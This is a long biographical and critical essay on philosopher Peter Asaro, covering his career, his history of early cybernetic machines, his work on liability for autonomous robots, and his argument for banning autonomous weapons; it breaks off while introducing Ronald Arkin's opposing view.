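# Peter Asaro: philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

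## Education, engineering work and academic posts

Peter Asaro is an American philosopher of science, technology and media who teaches at The New School, a university in New York. He became known outside philosophy for co-founding the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. ICRAC is an association of scholars that campaigns against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, but they have not yet started to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a statement of 20 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that the convention's Seventh Review Conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for such negotiations.

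Before working on arms control, Asaro wrote his doctorate on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which began in the 1940s. He also trained as a computer scientist and worked on robot vision, virtual reality and software that accepts questions in plain English.

### Degrees from Illinois

Asaro took all his graduate degrees, a master's in philosophy, a master's in computer science and a doctorate, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to his University of Ottawa biography. His New School faculty profile also lists a BA, but not the college or year. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with threats to human survival, gives the fullest account of his early career on its *Advisory Board* page. It dates the doctorate to 2006 and mentions that he helped to organise a graduate programme at Illinois in science, technology,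 information and medicine.

Sources differ on the field of Asaro's doctorate. His own biographies, at Ottawa and at ICRAC, say it was in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. The university's library record for the dissertation, Asaro (2006), *On the Origins of the Synthetic Mind*, lists Philosophy as both department and discipline, and Steven Wagner as chair of the doctoral committee. Both could be right. The Lifeboat Foundation refers to a History, Philosophy and Sociology of Science *Program*, so Asaro may have followed an interdisciplinary programme while the Philosophy department awarded the degree. This is a guess, but it would explain why both versions persist.

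A third version is harder to reconcile with the others. In Minor's *Choice in the Age of AI*, an interview that The New School's School of Media Studies published in 2024, Asaro recalls pursuing "Ph.D.s in both philosophy and computer science". For computer science, his biographies list only a master's degree. The record supports one doctorate, so he may have begun a second and left it, or the interview's editing may have merged two degrees.

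### Software, robots and a film

Asaro did his technical work at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications and the Beckman Institute for Advanced Science and Technology, both on the Illinois campus, and at a company called Iguana Robotics. The New School's list of his work includes virtual reality, data visualisation, sonification (representing data as sound), remote collaboration software, machine learning, robot vision, and neuromorphic robotics (robots with control circuits modelled on nervous systems). His biographies put the employers and fields into one sentence without dates, so it is hard to tell what he built where or how large his part was.

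Asaro's best-known engineering job was for Wolfram Research, where he helped design the natural language interface of Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram|Alpha is a "computational knowledge engine" that calculates answers from stored data and formulas, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages. The interface translates loosely worded English questions into precise queries that the engine can compute. For a question about the distance to Mercury, for example, it has to identify Mercury as the planet rather than the metal, and the quantity wanted as a distance that changes from day to day. According to The New School, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Bing also used the interface to answer mathematical questions.

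According to ICRAC's biography of Asaro, Wolfram|Alpha as a whole won one award at the 2010 South by Southwest festival, for technical achievement. According to The New School's biography, the interface won that award and best of show. Asaro claims only that he "was involved in the design" as part of a team.

Asaro also directed *Love Machine*, a 110-minute documentary from 2002, according to Peliplat's film listing. TV Guide says two film-makers travelled around the United States in 2000 to ask thinkers, artists, inventors and engineers whether humanoid robots would become people's slaves, friends or lovers. The film came out four years before Asaro finished his doctorate, so his interest in how people will live with robots predates his published work on robots at war.

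In October 2010 The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* mocked ICRAC's first big meeting and the credentials of the people behind it. The article introduced Asaro as a "philosopher and film maker", perhaps most famous for the film *Love Machine*, and left out his background in robotics and his computer science degree, the qualifications most relevant to the subject.

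### From Vienna to New York

Between his doctorate and The New School, Asaro held several short research posts, listed here in order based on the Lifeboat Foundation's page. The first was a fellowship at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna, where he made documentary films about how European Space Agency scientists work and designed a gallery exhibit on the effects of space science and satellites on everyday life. He then held a digital humanities fellowship at HUMlab, a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. Next, he moved to the Center for Cultural Analysis at Rutgers University in New Jersey, first as a fellow in "Mind and Culture" and then as a visiting scholar in "New Media Literacies". At Rutgers he also taught a course for the philosophy department called "Minds, Machines and Persons".

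Exact dates for these posts are not available, but his doctorate and press reports show roughly when he held them. Reports from 2009, the year ICRAC was founded, place him at Rutgers. By October 2010, according to The Register, he was in The New School's Department of Media Studies and Film. He therefore held four appointments in three countries within about four years.

Asaro was an assistant professor and director of the graduate programme in media studies at The New School in September 2016. The Carnegie Council's *Peter Asaro* describes him as an associate professor in a podcast from February 2020. His New School faculty profile still listed him as an associate professor in September 2025, but as a professor by July 2026. He was probably promoted between those two dates, although university web pages often lag behind appointments.

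His outside affiliations included a visiting fellowship at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy around 2015. Robohub's *Peter Asaro* (2015) includes a lunchtime talk he gave there on making policy for robots, which started from his view that drones and self-driving cars were arriving faster than the rules for them. The Museum of the Moving Image's *Peter Asaro* lists him at Princeton when a project that won funding in July 2015 had just begun.

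The same biography also lists Asaro as an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, which studies the law of new technology. Affiliate scholars work on the centre's subjects but have jobs elsewhere. Asaro held the title while he was an assistant professor in New York, according to his entry at NYCDH, the city's digital humanities network. His Stanford profile lists his subjects as drones, robotics, autonomous driving and privacy. He was later a visiting professor at the Center for Technology in Society at the Technical University of Munich. The University of Ottawa's biography describes that appointment as recent without giving a year, but it also describes the three-year project of 2015 as finished, which suggests a date of 2018 or later.

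In the autumn of 2026 Asaro taught "Digital War" and "Media Ethics" and supervised master's theses. The New School lists his spring 2027 courses as "A.I. Generated Deception", "Media Theory" and "Robots As Media". "Media Theory" has a section on aesthetics that he builds on *Art as Experience* by the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. He told Minor that he finds a clear criticism of AI in Dewey. On this reading, art conveys feelings and ideas that people cannot always put into words, and a program can imitate the patterns in earlier artists' work but has no emotional life of its own to express.

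He named two other influences in that interview. He took from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, the idea that society and technology form a single system and that nobody can study one without the other. The political theorist Hannah Arendt influenced him later. Asaro said her book *On Violence* warned that push-button killing could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because it would allow a more extreme kind of authoritarian rule.

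### Three funded projects

Outside funding has paid for three of Asaro's research projects, the earliest of which returned him to the history of technology. In 2010 the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the main professional body for robotics engineers, joined Indiana University in a project called "Robotics History: Narratives and Networks". The project marked the anniversary of George Devol and Joe Engelberger putting the first robot on a General Motors factory floor in 1961. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the team used interviews, online surveys and documents from the field to work out which people, institutions and ideas had shaped it. They also planned an online archive to preserve the field's first half-century. By 2015 they had recorded more than a hundred oral histories, according to the project description that Güner reposted in *Oral-History:Robotics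 History*.

Asaro's biographies describe an "Oral History of Robotics" that he "is completing", with the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an independent federal agency, as a second funder. Selma Šabanović of Indiana University led the project, though the biographies' wording could suggest that it was Asaro's own. He was the third of four authors on its article for the society's magazine, *Robotics Narratives and Networks* (Sabanovic, Milojevic and colleagues, 2015). His faculty profile still included the word "completing" in September 2026, eleven years after the interviews ended.

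The second project was Asaro's own and concerned law. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that works on the dangers of advanced technology, announced grants to 37 research teams. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project provided the money, about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Asaro received $116,974 for "Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents". Musk's name drew reporters who wanted to hear about machines taking over the world. Asaro told one of them that AI systems would be largely indifferent to people, and that this indifference could lead to great harm if the systems were badly designed. Stanford CIS reproduced his answer in *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*.

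Asaro set out to study what he called "the liability problem", and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, printed his summary of it. The problem arises when a self-driving car or a shopping program acts without supervision and hurts somebody or breaks the law. Courts usually look for a person who meant the harm or should have foreseen it, but the people who built and deployed the system may have been unable to predict what it would do. The system is not a proper legal agent, so nobody can sue or punish it, and the victim may have no one to turn to.

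Asaro proposed to first distinguish three things that the word "agent" conflates: causing an event, being legally responsible for it, and being morally responsible for it. A program can clearly cause an event, but it does not follow that it can be legally or morally responsible for one. He then planned to survey existing liability law and recommend rules that would compensate victims without stifling useful inventions.

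The project was meant to result in a book-length publication. By September 2016 it had produced one paper, for a symposium at Stanford that March, and many talks, including one at a White House workshop on AI in New York. The New School now describes the project as complete. Its list of Asaro's recent publications, which stops in 2019, contains articles and chapters but no book, though for years his profile has mentioned a book in progress on robotics and ethics.

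Asaro traces the third project, on deception by AI, to a sabbatical at the University of Washington in Seattle, which has one of the leading American centres for research on disinformation. He told Minor in 2024 that he had been there the year before. NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (April 2024)* lists his proposal, "AI-powered Influence, Deception and Manipulation", as research for a book. The grant was $74,991, according to the full list of grants from NEH (2024). It came from a new programme for humanities research on the dangers and opportunities of technology, which awarded $1.9 million to 19 projects that spring (NEH 2024). Asaro said he had two years to write.

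In the same interview, Asaro said that advertisers once addressed everybody at once. Then, as Shoshana Zuboff described in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, they learned to target individuals using data gathered by watching them. He argued that AI makes this targeting more accurate and the messages cheaper to tailor. He fears that the next generation or two of systems could have enough information about a person to threaten what that person values most, or to write convincingly as a friend or relative. Criminals, he said, had already used such information to fake ransom notes. As a first step, he wants much stronger privacy rules that keep personal information out of AI models of individual psychology.

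That would weaken the kind of manipulation he fears most, because a system cannot exploit secrets it doesn't have. It would do less about a forged video of a politician, which needs no private data about the viewer. Asaro also wants direct regulation of manipulation, but an interview leaves little room to set out the rules, and the book is the natural place to do so. His faculty profile did not list the book in September 2026, but that is weak evidence either way because the page lists nothing he published after 2019.

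## Working models: his history of early cybernetics

Asaro started his research with the history of AI, years before he wrote about its dangers. In *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, he recalls that he came to cybernetics in 1995 by "a strange route". He hoped that treating AI as a science with a history would ease the philosophical problems it had raised. Accounts of that history usually presented cybernetics as AI's predecessor, but when he read the cyberneticians, he found their approach to the mind much more sophisticated than AI's. His reading led him to the archives of the Biological Computer Laboratory, in the basement of the University of Illinois library. The laboratory had closed in the 1970s, and he wanted to know why even people in its home town had largely forgotten it.

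In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro explains the field's central idea, negative feedback, as a loop in which a mechanism receives information about the result of its own action, compares that result with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The cyberneticians thought that brains did something similar, and some of them built machines to test the idea's limits.

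### What a working model is

Philosophers of science have mostly treated models as abstractions, such as sets of equations, that connect a theory to data. Asaro (2006), in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, calls these "theoretical models" and adds another kind. A working model has a material form, so researchers can handle it, disturb it and experiment on it. It can also behave in ways its designer neither intended nor wanted. Asaro calls this capacity "material agency", a term he takes from the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering, and counts it as an advantage because a surprise may be worth explaining.

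Computer simulations are harder to distinguish from working models, since computers are material too. Asaro distinguishes them by what the builder is trying to do. Someone who writes a simulation wants the computer to carry out the mathematics as exactly as possible and blames the hardware for errors, while someone who builds a working model is more likely to want the hardware to contribute something that the mathematics does not easily express. He doesn't claim that the distinction is sharp, and places working models somewhere between simulations and scientific instruments.

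A working model does not have to resemble its subject in every respect. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose machine Asaro studied most closely, imagined four models of a cat's brain, each suited to some purpose: an exact copy in wax, a jelly that shook like the real brain when struck, a biochemical soup that reacted to drugs as the brain does, and a computer that gave the cat's responses to sounds. Another cat's brain would be the most accurate model, but it would be just as hard to study as the original.

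### The argument of the dissertation

In the 1940s, physiologists had theories about neurons and psychologists had theories about behaviour, but little connected the two. Researchers could not easily experiment on working brains, for technical, methodological and ethical reasons. Behaviourist psychologists therefore ignored what happened inside the brain, while physiologists studied a few cells at a time or the anatomy of brains, most of them dead. Psychiatrists did intervene in living brains, but these were sick or damaged.

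Asaro argues in his dissertation that the electronic brains of that decade, which historians have often dismissed as toys and publicity stunts, mediated between theories of neurons and theories of behaviour. The builders based the circuits on ideas about how nerves or feedback loops work, and the finished machines behaved a little like animals. A researcher could change a circuit and watch the behaviour change. Few observations linked neurology to psychology, so the machines' performance gave researchers in both fields something to observe and theorise about.

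Asaro's argument combines two existing ideas. Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, who study how scientists use models, had described models as mediators between theory and the world. Asaro was more interested in how models mediate between one theory and another. He took the "synthetic method" from Roberto Cordeschi, an Italian historian of AI. In this method, researchers try to understand something by building a system on stated principles and examining that system, instead of isolating variables in the original. Cordeschi had told the history of the method but, in Asaro's view, had not explained why it succeeded.

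Part of the explanation is that a single adaptive machine refutes the claim that only living tissue can adapt to its surroundings. Asaro rightly calls this a fairly weak form of argument, because it leaves open whether brains work the same way. But he thinks it was crucial when psychologists still had to defend the search for mechanisms at all.

### The Homeostat and the Tortoise

Ashby began designing the Homeostat in 1946 and first showed it in public in 1948. He started from equations for a system that keeps reorganising itself until it becomes stable, a property he called ultrastability. He then built four units out of war-surplus parts, mainly from old radar sets. Each was a box with rows of switches and, on top, a trough of water with a movable needle in it. Each unit sent a current to the other three, and the currents it received from them moved its needle.

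A needle at the centre of its trough meant that the unit was stable. If the needle moved away, it closed a circuit in which charge built up. When the charge passed a threshold, it triggered a switch called the Uniselector, which changed the unit's electrical resistance to another value from a randomised set. The switching repeated until a value brought the needle back to the centre. Because the four units affected one another, none could remain stable until all of them were.

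Ashby used this machine to repeat several experiments that others had done on animals. Sperry had cut and swapped the muscles in a monkey's arm so that the arm moved the opposite way, and the monkey quickly relearned to control it. Ashby flipped a switch that reversed the current through one unit. The needle moved the wrong way and the machine became unstable, but after a short search the Uniselector found a setting that worked. He also "punished" the machine by pushing a needle by hand, and when he alternated between two rules for punishment, it adapted to both. When he tied two needles together with string, which he had not planned for when he designed the machine, the machine still found an equilibrium.

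Ashby inferred that feedback and random search are enough for a general kind of learning. An animal has to keep certain quantities, such as its temperature, within limits. If it tries one action after another until those quantities return to normal, it can adapt to surroundings it was not prepared for. The comparison with Sperry's monkey gives this only limited support, since many different mechanisms could recover from a reversal. Asaro replies that Ashby's model was more abstract than any particular mechanism, and that Ashby was not asking whether animals have anything like a Uniselector.

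Asaro also asks whether anyone needed the Homeostat, given that mathematicians could have shown on paper everything it demonstrated. He answers that it showed vividly how random search could produce behaviour, and that some of its properties, such as how quickly it found a new equilibrium, could not be predicted from the equations. Speed is a real difference between a working model and a theoretical one, but its value for brain science is less clear, because nobody could infer the speed of a brain from the speed of the machine's surplus switches.

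In 1948, W. Grey Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity, built the first Tortoise from radar parts and the gears of an old gas meter. It was a three-wheeled robot with a shell. One motor drove the front wheel and a steering motor kept turning it, so the robot wandered in rough ellipses. A photocell always pointed the same way as the front wheel. When it received enough light, the steering motor stopped and the robot drove straight towards the light. If the robot hit something, the shell pressed against a switch that reversed the drive motor. When its batteries ran low, the robot headed for a bright light over its hutch, where it could recharge.

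These two sensors and two motors produced more kinds of behaviour than Walter had planned. In front of a mirror, a Tortoise reacted to its own pilot light, which Walter called self-recognition. Two Tortoises also reacted to each other's lights, which he called mutual recognition. He had fitted the light only to show when the steering was on, so he discovered both effects by accident.

Walter inferred that complex behaviour does not require complex circuits, and the Tortoise is good evidence for that. But the words he used to describe the robot imply more than this, since a robot can respond to its light in a mirror without any notion that the light is its own. Walter held only that an animal's circuits shared some relevant functions with the Tortoise's, not that they were the same. He later added learning circuits and trained his robots to respond to a whistle, much as Pavlov had trained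 dogs.

### A machine without a task

The physicist Heinz von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois in 1958. He was interested in self-organisation, which seemed to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics because living things become more ordered, while the law says that disorder tends to increase. He answered that organisms take in energy and order from their surroundings, so order can grow in one place even as overall disorder increases.

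Murray Babcock, one of von Foerster's doctoral students, turned this theory into the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, which he described in his dissertation of 1960. It consisted of electronic modules that researchers could connect into many different networks. There were three types:

- **Energy transducers** were artificial neurons, based on a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published in 1943.
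- **Facilitators** carried signals between the neurons. The more a facilitator carried, the more strongly it passed signals on, so the network developed preferred paths.
- **Autonomous components** fed signals into the network when its activity fell too low. Babcock made these signals random so that the other modules could not adapt to them.

Asaro argues that the automaton, which measured nothing and did no useful job, makes sense only as an embodiment of von Foerster's theory. It took energy and information from its surroundings and used them to create order among its own connections. Babcock had specified how each module would behave, but not what the whole network would do. If he had fixed the result in advance, the machine would have been "other-organized". The automaton also let researchers watch a process that is too fast, too slow or too small to see in living things.

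Asaro thinks such machines gave researchers insights they could not have reached by reflection alone. Even so, digital simulations had displaced them by the late 1960s. A laboratory could copy a program onto tape and run it on a similar computer, whereas rebuilding one of von Foerster's machines took months, and two hand-built copies might behave very differently. Asaro presents this as a practical disadvantage, but it is also a difficulty for his account of working models. He values the models' ability to behave unexpectedly, which also makes their results hard for others to check.

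### Were they publicity stunts?

Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from the builders. Walter wrote in 1953 that his device was "in the nature of a toy rather than a tool", and Asaro prints the remark above his own description of the machines. Von Foerster and his colleagues also used the word "toy" for the Numarete, which counted objects placed on a grid of photocells. The Tortoises appeared at the Festival of Britain, on BBC television and in *Life* magazine. Asaro calls the Tortoise "fairly simple and theoretically trivial" in his historical essay.

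Asaro's defence is that publicity can also be part of science. Ashby thought that watching a good model at work led people to see further consequences of an idea, and he built machines for teaching. Asaro compares the electronic brains to the mechanical demonstrations that helped Newton's physics gain acceptance in England. In his view, researchers have to justify theories and also pass on knowledge and skills, which is easier with a machine that people can see and handle.

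That is a good answer to the claim that the machines were *only* stunts, but the evidence that they brought neurology and psychology closer together is thinner. The 2006 article relies heavily on what Ashby and Walter wrote about their own work. Its best outside support comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who in 1961 credited Ashby with the idea of random search, but that shows influence on AI. Asaro names no physiologists or psychologists in the article who changed a theory or an experiment because of one of these machines. His case is stronger for the Homeostat, which had an explicit theory behind it, than for the Tortoise.

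Ashby's next machine, the Dynamic and Multistable System (DAMS), was larger than the Homeostat, and its behaviour was too complex for him to make out the patterns in it. He gave up after nearly seven years and left most of the episode out of his publications. DAMS had plenty of material agency, but a machine's surprising behaviour is of little use to a scientist who can't interpret it.

### Recovering Ashby's work

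According to the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, it was almost impossible in the 1990s to find anything substantial written about Ashby. Asaro helped to change that. In von Foerster's correspondence he found a rumour that Ashby, on his deathbed, had told his wife to destroy his scientific notebooks. This seemed out of character, so in 1998 Asaro began contacting former students, colleagues, archivists and even unrelated people named Ashby. The following year he reached Ashby's grandsons and learned that the family still had the notebooks, 25 volumes with about 7,400 pages. The family deposited them in the British Library in 2003.

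Also in 1999, Asaro compiled *Bibliography*, a list of more than a hundred of Ashby's publications. It corrected errors and omissions in a 1972 list, though he warned that it still lacked several book reviews and perhaps some undiscovered works. In 2004 he helped organise a conference at Illinois for the centenary of Ashby's birth, and he and the systems scientist George Klir edited the papers as a special issue of the *International Journal of General Systems*. Asaro's own paper was on Ashby's last years, when Ashby was developing an idea of the embodied mind that later became important in robotics.

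Asaro's *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers* (2008) discussed Ashby's philosophy more broadly. An intelligence amplifier is a system that can make better choices than the person who controls it. Principia Cybernetica's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess computer. It can play no better than its programmer if the programmer specifies every good move, but it can overtake the programmer if it considers more alternatives, remembers its successes and failures better and decides faster. The Homeostat already did something like this crudely, since it found settings that Ashby had not chosen for it.

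### The link to autonomous weapons

Asaro has connected this history to his later work on weapons in Asaro (2016), *Roberto Cordeschi on cybernetics and autonomous weapons*. Cordeschi had traced autonomous weapons back to cybernetics. The connection is direct, because during the Second World War Norbert Wiener, who later gave cybernetics its name, worked on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns by continually correcting for the movement of the plane. The device never worked very well, but Wiener and his colleagues learned from it how important feedback was.

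Cordeschi developed Wiener's later warnings about unreliable automatic systems, and added that people working with machines are unreliable too. He also considered the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible danger can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. He found the principle inadequate and thought a ban on autonomous weapons unworkable. Asaro, who had called for such a ban, challenges what Wiener and the early cyberneticians assumed about purpose and knowledge in his abstract, printed in Paradigmi's *Sommari/Abstracts* (2015). He draws instead on second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of what must be explained, to examine the risks of the weapons and the practical value of banning them. Asaro wished he had had the chance to try to convince Cordeschi.

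Asaro thus draws the link through second-order cybernetics, and the abstract does not mention working models. His interest in ethics does not seem to have begun with the history of cybernetics. Lifeboat's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, an undated biography, lists that history as continuing work and describes his project on the ethics of autonomous systems as an extension of his interests in engineering ethics and participatory design, in which a technology's users help to design it.

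## Who answers for a robot, and who may decide to kill

Other scholars cite Asaro mostly on who should answer for the harm a robot does and whether a machine may decide to kill a person. He took up the first question while at Rutgers. In an early paper, *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro placed robots on a continuum from things with no morality to full moral agents, and warned against treating them as moral agents too early. He thought legal theory might be more helpful than moral theory in dividing responsibility when many people and machines have contributed to a harm.

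This is a sensible place to start, because courts must decide cases before philosophers agree on what an agent is. Courts already have rules for harm done by faulty goods, employees, children and animals. Asaro applies these rules to robots to see where the rules fail.

### Three kinds of law and one delivery robot

He did this first in a 2007 workshop paper, *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective*, and again in "A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn", a chapter in *Robot Ethics*, which MIT Press released (Lin, 2011). In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) extended the analysis to machines that keep learning after purchase.

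An invented case shows how the rules work. A café leases a delivery robot that keeps learning its routes. One evening the robot cuts through a car park and breaks a cyclist's leg.

The cyclist would first think of suing the manufacturer under product liability. Courts ask whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, and whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. If somebody at the factory fitted a sensor badly, existing law covers the case. Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots* quotes Asaro as saying that product liability mostly applies to robots "as it always has". But the case is harder if the sensor worked and the robot had learned from months of deliveries that the car park was usually empty. Asaro argues that engineers can test what a machine has already learned but can't predict what it will learn from data nobody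 has yet collected. The manufacturer may then have foreseen everything it reasonably could.

The cyclist could turn to the café instead. Under the law of agency, an employer usually pays for damage an employee causes while doing the job, such as hitting a parked car on a delivery round. If the employee has taken the truck to visit a friend, lawyers call the trip a frolic, and the employee pays. By this analogy, the café is liable if the robot was delivering coffee. But suppose the robot had learned to leave its round and wait in a sunny spot that kept its battery warm. That would be a frolic, so the café would not be liable, and the robot could not be liable in its place because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

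Criminal law requires intent, or negligence serious enough to count as a crime, and neither the café owner nor the engineers showed either, so the remaining candidate for punishment is the robot. The title of the 2011 chapter plays on a remark by Edward Thurlow, lord chancellor of England around 1800. As Fortune (2015) retells it, he doubted that a company could have a conscience, since it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". A robot does have a body, but it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. In slides from January 2017, Asaro listed retribution, reform and deterrence as the aims of punishment. Switching off a robot achieves neither retribution nor deterrence if the robot doesn't mind. Engineers could reform it with a software update, which doesn't require a trial. Asaro also asks whether a court would be punishing one robot or every copy of its program.

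Most lawyers who have written on this agree with him about present machines. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, hold that robots are unsuitable for criminal punishment mainly because they can't conceive of themselves as morally responsible. Mulligan, in *Revenge Against Robots*, argues that punishing the robot itself might give an injured person some satisfaction. That may be true, but the cyclist would still have medical bills to pay.

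Compensation is the easier part of the problem, and existing law has several ways to provide it. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist could recover everything from the richest party that shared the fault. Under strict liability, which applies to people who keep tigers, the manufacturer or owner pays for any damage, even if nobody was careless. Insurance could spread the cost. Asaro doubts that these rules will be enough, because manufacturers who expect to pay for everything will stop customers from modifying their robots, small firms and hobbyists will leave the field, and insurers can't price a risk that they can't estimate. His objection to strict liability is thus mostly about lost innovation, and doesn't show that victims would go without compensation unless the liable firm goes bankrupt. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* proposes a narrower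 rule that would make whoever deploys a machine liable for harm it does in the course of deployment, and would treat the machine as a legal agent but not a person. The café would then pay for most accidents, although a court might still have to decide whether sitting in the sun was part of the deployment.

### Could the robot share the blame?

In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2013), Thomas Hellström, a computer scientist at Umeå University, introduced the term "autonomous power" for how much a machine can do and decide on its own. He argued that people become readier to hold a robot responsible as that power grows, especially if the robot can learn. People already say that a trained dog or a growing child should have known better. The engineer who built a learning robot may also have had little to do with what it learned. On this view, responsibility could gradually shift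 from the makers to the machine, which might one day rightly bear some of it.

Much of this is a prediction about whom people will blame, and people can blame the wrong party. Hellström recognized this danger and wanted designers to be able to control unwanted tendencies to blame robots. Asaro partly agrees with him. His 2006 continuum allows for machines with some moral capacity, and in 2016 he accepted that artificial agents might at some point become legal and moral agents. He thought that would be the easier problem, because the law could then treat them much as it treats other persons. The hard cases come earlier, when a machine acts without supervision but can't answer for what it does. If courts let such a machine share the blame, the people who deployed it would owe less.

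Keeping a person at the controls doesn't always make the blame clear either. Asaro told Communications of the ACM that things would get complicated when a driver took over from a self-driving car that seemed to be doing something unsafe. A court would then have to decide from eyewitness accounts whether the manufacturer or the driver was at fault.

Weapons raise a further difficulty because the harm is intended. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that this puts a special legal and moral burden on whoever uses them. A car company can accept strict liability for accidents and has a commercial reason to prevent them. It is much harder to see who would do the same in a war. The person who deployed the weapon might not have been able to predict what it would do, and a commander might escape a charge they would have faced if soldiers had done the same thing. Even a perfect system of compensation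 would not settle whether a machine should have made the decision at all.

### The argument of 2012, premise by premise

ICRAC's founding statement had said that machines should not decide to kill people. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, supplied an argument for it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only under limited conditions, and never when it is arbitrary.
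2. In war, somebody has to judge whether those conditions hold, and this takes interpretation as well as the application of rules.
3. The law gives that duty to human beings. It requires them to consider the lives at stake, which is more than reaching the correct answer.
4. A commander may delegate the authority to kill only to another responsible human, and must then oversee that person.
5. A machine is not a responsible human, so nobody may delegate the authority to it, and states should say so in a treaty.

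The first premise comes from human rights law and is the least controversial. For the second, Asaro discusses the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Distinction depends on what people are doing as well as who they are, because civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidelines, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is specifically designed to do so in support of one side and against the other. Someone who shoots at a soldier in self-defence against an unlawful attack fails the last test, although a camera might record the same movements as in an ambush.

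Proportionality is harder still. It requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military advantage. There is no fixed measure for weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the lives of a family, and Asaro argues that commanders partly settle such values as they judge.

Asaro's argument depends most on the third premise. He says the law of war is "anthropocentric" because it was written for human combatants and appeals to their compassion and judgement. He compares it to a trial. Due process, he argues, is the right to question a rule and how someone has applied it, and to appeal to human understanding. A defendant judged by a program would lose that right, even if the program always reached the correct verdict.

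His definition of an autonomous weapon follows from this. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For Asaro, a system is autonomous if it carries out either the "target" or the "engage" step without direct human control. *Robots and Respect* describes definitions ranging from a weapon that can operate without direct oversight to one that has free will and is responsible for its own actions. Asaro's definition is near the less demanding end and doesn't require the weapon to be intelligent, so a crude gun turret could qualify.

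Asaro thinks the person who decides to use force needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. Pressing a button is not enough. He imagines a poorly trained operator who approves a list of targets on a screen one after another, and who may be no better than an automaton. His position is close to what campaigners now call meaningful human control, the demand that a person decide on each use of force and understand it well enough to answer for it. Asaro's moral argument for a ban therefore already implied a strict version of human control, as *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes some older arguments did. For this reason, the paper finds the campaign's shift in emphasis from a ban towards meaningful human control less radical than it looks.

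### What he would allow, regulate or forbid

On 13 May 2025, Asaro gave a shorter version of the argument on behalf of ICRAC at an informal UN meeting in New York. In Asaro (2025), *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, he said that proportionality is a judgement about the value of a target, of the buildings a community depends on and, above all, of human lives. He argued that because these values are not numbers, a programmer who assigns numbers to them does so arbitrarily, and one who trains a system to learn them from data gives up responsibility for them. Only a moral agent can understand such values, because understanding them comes from living a human life. An algorithm is not a moral agent, so any life it decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

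He also followed the outline of the Red Cross's two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the others, the Red Cross proposes limits on the kinds of target, on the area and duration of an attack, and on use near civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

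Asaro would allow an autonomous weapon to target a tank, which is a military object by nature, but only under rules that let humans supervise safely. He would forbid any automated process to target a school where troops have stored ammunition. An attack on the school may be lawful, but the school is a civilian object, and whether to hit it depends on what it is worth to each side.

Foot soldiers are the hardest case. Asaro accepts that a lawyer could class infantry with tanks, since both are military by nature and dangerous. But he argues that force in war should aim to remove a threat, and that killing the people who pose it is only a means to that end. Those who use a weapon against a tank accept that the crew may die, but when a weapon targets people, killing them becomes the goal. Its designers would also have to write a digital profile of a human target, and would thereby authorise the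 killing in advance. He would therefore forbid weapons that target people.

Asaro's position on tanks is hard to reconcile with his own theory. In 2012 he wanted an informed human decision in "each and every use of force", and his definition covered any system that chose its own targets. In 2025 he was willing to regulate a weapon that picks out a tank and kills the four people in it, although nobody has considered those four. If every life that an algorithm decides to take is taken arbitrarily, it is hard to see why theirs are not. He could reply that the supervisor made the decision, or that the algorithm chose a vehicle and not its crew. The first reply weakens his standard for a human decision, and the second makes little practical difference to the crew. The simplest explanation is that he accepted a compromise that states might sign, which is reasonable for a campaigner but makes the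 treaty he now supports less strict than his argument.

### Would a better machine change the answer?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known opposing case. He proposed to translate the law of war and a mission's orders into constraints on a robot's software. An "ethical governor" would block any action that the constraints prohibit.

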